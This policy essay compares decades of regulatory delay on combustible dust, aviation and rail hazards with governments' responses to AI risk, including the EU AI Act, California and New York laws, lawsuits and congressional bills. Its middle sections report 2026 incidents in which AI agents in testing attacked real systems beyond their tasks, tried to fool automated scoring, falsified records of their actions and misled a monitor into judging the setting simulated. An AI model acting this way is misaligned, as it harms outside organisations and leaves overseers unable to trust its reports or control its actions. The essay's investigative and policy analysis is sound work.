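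The FAA took twelve years to act, but it did so without a deadline from Congress. It had two advantages over OSHA. It approves every airliner design, so it knew exactly which aircraft needed the change, while OSHA could not say within a factor of ten how many plants had dangerous dust. The FAA also employed engineers who could work directly on reducing the cost. The 1998 and 2001 cost estimates were probably reasonable when they were made, but they went out of date because somebody kept looking for a cheaper method. OSHA never produced an estimate for dust that others could refine.

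### Do deadlines make an agency faster?

Congress or the courts had set time limits for nine of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO studied. Those nine took about 55 months on average, compared with a calculated average of about 100 months for the other 49. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from steps such as inviting public comment on a proposal.

Those averages cannshow that the deadlines sped up the rules, because Congress might set deadlines mainly for rules that are already popular or nearly finished. One test is to see how long OSHA had been working on a standard when Congress ordered it to act. The table shows this for the five orders the House committee listed when considering H.R. 5522, the 2008 dust bill. It uses GAO's dates for the standards and the laws' effective dates.

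| Standard | Months of work before Congress's order | Months from the order to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | 0 | 29 |
| Chemical plants | 37 | 15 |
| Blood-borne infections | 48 | Less than 1 |
| Lead in construction | 24 | 6 |
| Safer needles | 26 | 2 |

Almost three-quarters of the total time had passed before Congress stepped in. Its order on blood-borne infections came ten days before OSHA published a rule it had been writing for four years, so the order can have saved very little time. GAO noted that OSHA had already done some of the work on needles too. Much of the gap between 55 months and 100 months probably reflects which rules Congress chose to act on.

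The other two cases suggest that deadlines speed up rulemaking. OSHA had worked on lead in construction for two years without proposing a rule, then issued one within about six months once Congress let it skip the proposal. It started its hazardous waste standard from nothing and finished in 29 months, less than a third of the usual time for a standard without a deadline. A dust standard in 2008 would have been much like the hazardous waste case, since OSHA had not begun work on it. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the House bill's 18 months was too short and that three years was achievable.

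Mine safety officials told GAO that deadlines make priorities clear but sometimes push other work aside. If a deadline for a dust rule had delayed OSHA's silica rule by a month, about 50 more people would eventually have died, by the agency's own estimate. That is more than a dust rule would probably save in 15 years. OSHA might have avoided the delay by hiring more staff, but a deadline does not provide the money to hire them.

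A deadline for an agency is easier to enforce than one for an industry. The FRA wrote its rule on time or close to it because it only had to produce a document. To enforce the 2015 deadline against the railroads, the government would have had to let commuter trains stop.

### How often do regulators follow recommendations?

Recipients usually act on the NTSB's safety recommendations. The agency has issued more than 15,800 since 1967. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it closed 67 in 2025 because the recipient had taken acceptable action and nine because the recipient had not, a success rate of 88%. Some years earlier, when it had issued about 12,100, the agency reported a success rate of almost 82%, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*.

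The CSB's website lists 1,047 recommendations, of which 927 (89%) are closed. The CSB closes recommendations for several reasons, so this figure is a weak measure of how many were carried out. The 927 presumably include the four old requests for a dust standard, which OSHA never met.

By these measures, it is unusual for a request to go unmet for twenty years. But the totals combine requests that vary widely in difficulty. One of the NTSB's recent successes was better inspection advice for a small aircraft, the DHC-3, which the manufacturer could add to its maintenance guidance. Getting a regulator to impose a large cost on an industry is much harder. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* reports that the NTSB labelled nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA over 25 years as closed with unacceptable action or as superseded after a later crash. Trains'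 *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) covered a similar analysis, which found that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. That is about 6%, far below 82%, though journalists looking for inaction may have chosen their sample accordingly.

The dust request therefore looks unusual compared with the average recommendation, but fairly ordinary among requests for expensive federal rules. The request for train control was also unmet until 2008.

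### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

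The FAA had published a helicopter route that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet (61 metres) would pass only about 75 feet (23 metres) below a jet coming in to land. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony that the NTSB's chairwoman gave to Congress, set out how much the FAA could have known:

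- In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of the airport's own controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and repeated the idea in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers did not adopt it.
- The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart specifications used hotspots only for traffic on the ground.
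- Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.
- Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 occasions when a helicopter on the two river routes came within 500 feet (150 metres) of an airplane. Nobody at the FAA had used the data to look for such encounters.

The warning signs of this hazard were clearer than those for dust. Near misses occurred every few days or weeks, and the FAA owned most of the records. But its reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They examined 874 automated reports of possible conflicts around the airport between 2022 and 2025 and classified none as a near collision.

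The NTSB had also been asking for better equipment. Most aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the receivers for air tours in crowded areas. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. About two months later, the jet's crew got their only warning 19 seconds before the collision. In the NTSB's simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have warned them 59 seconds before impact.

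The FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB formally asked, it took the dangerous section of the route off its charts. Controllers had proposed much the same change after 2013. It needed no new equipment and no seven-year rulemaking, so neither cost nor procedure can explain the years of delay. More likely, the people who saw the danger had no authority to change the route, and those who did were not looking at the data.

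The equipment mandate has taken longer. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026 (Aero Corner, *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, 2026). In July the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the problems. Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November but were still arguing over military aircraft (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

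Congressional negotiators announced a full agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the collision. The agreement would require ADS-B In by 2031, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). It would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position, excluding routine and training flights, according to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The agreement was not yet law. *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that leaders expected to put it in a year-end package, probably the government funding bill, with a vote likely that week.

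The 2008 Chatsworth train collision killed fewer people but led to a law in 34 days, probably because both chambers of Congress already had a bill ready. Congress later extended that law's deadline for installing train control, which is a reason to treat the 2031 deadline as provisional too.

### Focusing events, and what disasters teach badly

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the fullest account of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, and hits a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at about the same time, which leaves officials no chance to play the problem down before everyone else hears about it.

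Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster changed policy more when an organised group already had a solution to offer. Seismologists and engineers lobbied for better earthquake preparation, but hurricanes had few such advocates. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock over an oil pollution law, which Congress passed the following year.

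Train control fits this theory well, because the NTSB had been recommending it for almost forty years when the Chatsworth trains collided. The helicopter route also fits well. Imperial Sugar is harder to explain. It met every part of the definition and the remedy was ready, but public attention lasts months and an OSHA standard takes years, so once people lost interest, all that remained was OSHA's promise to write a rule. After Chatsworth, Congress passed a statute before people lost interest, and it stayed in force afterward.

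No statute required the fuel tank rule either, so a statute is not strictly necessary to end a long delay. The FAA acted after a disaster sixteen times as deadly as Imperial Sugar, while the NTSB kept the issue on its list of most wanted improvements from 2002 and the solution was getting cheaper.

A quick response to a disaster can also address the wrong cause. Many people first suspected that a bomb had destroyed TWA 800. By October 1996, less than three months after the explosion, Congress had passed new measures on airport security and bomb detection. The FBI closed its criminal investigation in November 1997 without finding evidence of a crime. The security measures may have been worthwhile for other reasons, but the rule addressing the actual cause came almost twelve years after them.

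Train control was the right remedy for Chatsworth, but Congress barely considered its cost. The economist Jerry Ellig searched the hearings and committee reports behind the 2008 law, which he described as a $12.5 billion mandate. He found no analysis of the safety problem's causes and extent, other solutions, or their costs and benefits. Ellig worked at the Mercatus Center, which is generally sceptical of regulation, but the FRA's figures support his complaint. Most people who die on US railways are trespassers or are hit at level crossings, and train control does little to prevent either kind of death. If Congress had taken more time, it might have directed some of the money towards preventing these deaths.

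Hindsight makes it hard to say which warnings officials should have heeded. After a collision, investigators search the files and find the reports that pointed to it, but they seldom search the files of airports where nothing happened. Homendy's testimony cites research estimating that 81–87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are false alarms or need no action, so a controller who treated each one as an emergency could not do the job. The evidence at Reagan National was stronger than such alerts because the close encounters clustered in a few places, including the place where the aircraft later collided. But there were other clusters north and south of the airport, and no one could have known from the record of close calls where a collision would happen first.

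Train control and fuel tanks are well-known cases because they ended in a rule, so what they have in common may not explain what ends a long delay. The same features may be just as common among recommendations that went nowhere. Supporters of a combustible dust rule could point to a disaster, a proven set of safeguards, union support and a majority in the House. If OSHA had issued the rule, those would now look like the reasons it succeeded.

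## How do warnings about catastrophic AI risk differ from warnings about dust?

Supporters of a dust rule could point to a disaster, a count of the dead and a proven remedy. People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe mostly fear that someone will use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon, or that people will lose control of AI systems that act by themselves. Neither has happened, so there are no deaths to count, and nobody can show that a particular safeguard would have prevented such a disaster.

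### What the AI warnings rest on

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say on the contents. Some of the risks they covered have already caused documented harm, while others, including loss of control, are uncertain but could be severe. The experts thought the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to permanently escape human control, though the systems were getting better at working alone.

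AI improves quickly but evidence of its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose a useless measure, and one that waits may act too late. The experts called this the "evidence dilemma". They also could not say how fast AI would improve. The law firm Wiggin quotes their view that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. Dust does not pose this dilemma, because sugar burns the same way it did when the NFPA issued its first dust code in 1923.

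Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come mostly from expert judgement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A different group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by an inability to control AI. The outcome cannot be more likely to happen through that one cause than through any cause at all. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but its percentages are not measurements like the figure of 4.6 dust deaths a year.

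Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them. These tests can miss a great deal, partly because a model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of the behaviour behind its worst incident that year.

AI developers' own risk reports are only as good as the developers' willingness to publish bad news. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models and reviews these reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on AI-driven research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. METR reviewed the August report in *Review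 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version given to METR added that it was plausible the company had passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The gap is small, but a reader of the public version would have been more confident than the company was.

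### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

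The incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can organise an attack that no person ordered, and that a leading company can fail to prevent it. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but the investigators found no aim beyond getting a passing score. Activity declined as many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so the incident does not show that such agents would be hard to stop.

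After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, and in September it added a fourth. According to each test's instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

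Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real and the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had discounted evidence that would have kept them from finishing the task and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercise.

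Anthropic's search counted the runs in which harm was possible, a figure OSHA never had for dust. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But this first search missed some runs with internet access, so a fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The rate also changes with each new model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

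A simple reading is that the companies were careless about ordinary computer security. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Some analysts suspected showmanship. One joked in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one.

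Containment does not explain every case, though. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring systems, itself an AI, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the setting was simulated.

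*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The 2026 incidents rank low on severity. They also seem to rank low on persistence, although some went uninterrupted because nobody had noticed them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while". That recalls the small fires that workers at Imperial Sugar and Didion Milling learned to ignore. Those fires were direct evidence of the larger danger, because a small dust fire and a fatal explosion have the same fuel. Predicting a catastrophe from the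 2026 incidents also requires assuming that much more capable systems will keep the same faults and get past better safeguards. That is plausible, and the incidents make it more so, but they do not prove it.

### Who can investigate an AI incident?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident the way the Chemical Safety Board investigates a factory explosion, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the July attack had OpenAI's consent.

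The difference shows up in the terms of the investigations:

| | Chemical Safety Board | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal power to enter sites and compel testimony | Six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, by agreement | Internal data and staff interviews, by agreement |
| Scope | The Board decides | OpenAI chose the dates; earlier incidents in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems fell outside | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
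| Publication | No other agency may vet reports before they reach Congress | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

Working by agreement has advantages. The OpenAI investigators published their findings 44 days after the end of the period they studied, while the Board took six and a half years to finish its Didion investigation. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts after they complained that their data were incomplete. METR is also well funded. According to METR, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, roughly five times the Board's annual budget. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models worth about $400,000.

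An investigator who needs a company's permission has a reason not to offend it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that concern about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the case with a plane crash, arguing that the public would be furious if a manufacturer could limit the inquiry in this way. By early November METR had published at least ten reviews, tests or investigations of OpenAI's or Anthropic's work that year, so much of the outside scrutiny of both companies depends on one nonprofit staying on good terms with them.

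Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and lets employees share confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults like those of 2026, though it is not itself a catastrophe.

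Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

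Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee in London, tried to get the missing evidence by asking Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), replying for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked again for a copy in confidence, by 11 December. A legislature can keep the report confidential, so the risk of helping competitors is a much weaker reason for refusing him than for withholding the evidence from the public.

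In 2008 the Chamber of Commerce's lawyer pointed to gaps in the CSB's data on dust incidents. He was partly right, and he could make the argument because the Board had published what it knew. A critic who thinks METR's estimate is too high or too low has much less published information to examine.

### Proposals for an investigator and for reporting

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to demand documents and testimony, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only after clearly defined events and limit each investigation to the incident in question, and the law would keep certain information confidential. One agency would take the lead so a company did not face several inquiries at once.

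In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a similar body, a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A body like the NTSB could avoid the problem of consent, but it could not issue rules, so its recommendations could go unanswered for years, as the CSB's did.

According to The Decoder, METR says a good investigation should establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's remedy would remove it. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Finding the cause may be the hardest step. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased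 reasoning and could not find a single root cause.

An investigator also has to hear about an incident. California and the European Union already require some reporting by the largest developers, and a bill introduced in the US House in June would make developers of frontier AI report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what reporting rules existed and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Byrne's committee proposed asking developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, unauthorised copying and evidence that human control may be failing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear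 before Business Committee*, 2026).

Mandatory reports would let a government start counting AI incidents before anyone dies, much earlier than for dust. Defining a reportable incident will be difficult, because too narrow a definition would miss the unusual cases that matter and too broad a one would make them hard to find. A reporting law also needs people whose job is to study the reports, since the FAA had years of radar records showing close encounters near Reagan National Airport and did not use them.

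### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether the true risk is greater than zero. In their view, drastic measures to prevent it, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with other harms.

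If skeptics of catastrophic AI risk are right, the comparison with dust fails. OSHA knew that dust was killing people and knew how to prevent the deaths. Governments would have no such knowledge about AI, so it would be reasonable for them to wait for better evidence before restricting it.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that AI will spread slowly. Scott Alexander and colleagues argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people, including professionals such as doctors, were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. The incidents of 2026 are a better objection. The agents did their damage during testing, and some were unreleased internal models, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

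The lack of any record also makes the usual arithmetic nearly useless. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, about twice that of dust. Preventing them would be worth about $137 million a year at the Department of Transportation's value per life. If the chance is one in 10,000, the figure rises to $13.7 billion a year. Regulators can't tell from experience which figure is closer to the truth. Even at a constant rate of one catastrophe every ten years, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in four years.

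The sceptics are right that catastrophic AI risk is not as well documented as the danger from dust, and that a government could reasonably refuse to ban a technology on the present evidence. But waiting makes sense only if somebody is collecting better evidence. OSHA spent years asking the public for figures that a survey could have supplied. AI companies hold most of the evidence about AI risk and decide who sees it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They recommended incident reporting in their original essay, and later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several forecasters who expect far faster change, in which both sides endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting.

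### What could speed or slow a response

Several differences from dust should make it easier for governments to act on AI:

- **Few firms.** A handful of companies build frontier AI, whereas a dust rule might have covered anywhere from 30,000 to 427,000 plants. Officials could visit every developer and would not need a survey to find them.
- **Public attention.** The July break-in hurt nobody, yet members of Congress had proposed two bills in response within days, according to Reuters (2026). Most dust accidents kill one or two people and get little national notice.
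- **Better records.** Investigators never established what ignited the sugar at Port Wentworth, while those at OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning step by step. That advantage will shrink if agents get better at falsifying their records.
- **Support from some developers.** White told Byrne that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Developers may prefer rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, but few mill owners asked for any rule at all.

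Others should make it harder:

- **Rapid change.** OSHA takes almost eight years to write a standard. Anthropic was already testing a successor to Mythos 5 within weeks of disclosing that model's incident, so detailed technical requirements could be out of date before they took effect. A rule can avoid some of this by fixing the result and leaving the method open, as the FAA's fuel tank rule did.
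- **Rivalry between states.** A government may fear that strict rules would hand the lead to another country. Nobody worried that cleaner sugar refineries would weaken national defence. Byrne's committee planned to ask what stops competition between companies or countries from producing "a race to the bottom in safety".
- **Secrecy.** Anthropic's reason for its redactions was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The more valuable the information is to competitors, the harder it will be to publish the proof that a rule is necessary.
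- **No settled remedy.** The NFPA had written down how to prevent dust explosions decades before the CSB asked for a rule. Developers can isolate their tests better, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops when its task would harm someone.

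## What do these causes predict about AI regulation, and have the predictions held?

Some causes of the dust rule's delay were not specific to dust. OSHA lacked the figures its legal tests required, its rulemaking took longer than presidencies lasted, disasters were too rare to hold attention, and inspections partly made up for the missing rule. If governments treat warnings about catastrophic AI risk the same way, we should expect five things.

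| Prediction | Basis in the earlier cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed binding rules will arrive years after the models they were written for | OSHA takes 93 months on average to finish a standard | A detailed rule in force within two years of its proposal |
| Before mass casualties, laws will require disclosure more often than limits | OSHA finished the labelling rule for dust but not the safety standard | Laws that forbid or restrict something before anyone has died |
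| Early responses to incidents will use general powers that already exist | Inspectors relied on the General Duty Clause | Regulators responding first with powers written for AI |
| Bills with hard deadlines will stall, and elections will reset priorities | The 2008 dust bill died in the Senate, and the rule came and went with presidents | Congress passing such a bill, or a new majority carrying on as before |
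| Fast action will follow a visible disaster or a legal deadline that is enforced | Congress ordered train control 34 days after the Chatsworth collision | Binding rules adopted quickly with neither |

Much of the AI record was public before anyone could have drawn these predictions from the dust case, so a good fit with that record is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in 2006 would have been.

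### Rules that trail the models

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of whether rules lag behind models, because it is far more detailed than any American AI law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023. Developers must document these models. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, they must normally also test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

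These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By then GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators settled the text, was more than three years old.

Other parts of the act will take longer. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a package of changes, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027 and those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Song (2026) of the South Korean news site Wikitree. The second date is seven years and three months after the Commission's proposal, a little less than OSHA's average. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes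 were mostly cosmetic and had only given Brussels more time.

California was much quicker. SB 53, its law on frontier AI, went from introduction to signature in under nine months and took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). The state could move fast partly because the law leaves the details to the companies, which write their own safety plans and must follow them. So the prediction has held for detailed rules but not for general duties.

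A late rule can also still be up to date. A duty to test a model for serious risks applies as well to the models of 2026 as to GPT-4. Numerical thresholds go out of date faster. Anthropic (2026) noted in its June policy framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The main bill before Congress would let officials raise its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a summary of the bill mentions no power to lower it.

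### Disclosure before limits

California has tried limits as well as disclosure. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

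Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, describe the risks of each new model and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside audits a few weeks before the signing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "measure of legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

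New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

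Both states dropped the limits and kept the disclosure duties, as predicted. The two laws are not independent evidence, though, because New York borrowed so much from California.

Disclosure laws pass easily partly because they burden companies little. Most large developers were already publishing safety reports by choice, which may be why SB 53 met less resistance than a dust rule would have, since few sawmills were already writing dust hazard analyses. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, gave a good reason to make the reports compulsory when it argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

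The EU is the main exception, because its lawmakers passed an AI act without a mass-casualty event to prompt them. The act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. The Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model or order it off the market.

### Old powers for new incidents

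On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, but the claims described in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) rest on much older law, namely the state's ban on unfair business practices and its rules on public nuisance.

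General powers let Bonta move quickly. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later. His office also obtained a figure that voluntary investigations had not published. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. However, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it was working on a problem that faced "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

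The old law fits the hazard badly in other ways. Each proven violation carries a civil penalty of $2,500 for each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Counting by the number of people misled could make it far higher, and California also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. But part of the case depends on OpenAI having misled people, whereas the General Duty Clause at least addresses the hazard itself. A developer that had openly admitted its poor containment would be harder to sue for deception, however dangerous its tests were.

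The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also used existing powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company took two of its models offline for everyone. The administration imposed this limit with powers Congress had not written for AI safety.

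In the United States, then, the prediction has held well. The EU had powers designed for the purpose. From 2 August, days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, the Commission could demand access to frontier models. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small staff, though it has only a handful of leading developers to watch, while OSHA has millions of workplaces to cover. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

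### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed the attack. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican among the four, cited the escape in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. But the bill predates the incident, since the sponsors had published a longer draft in June.

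The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
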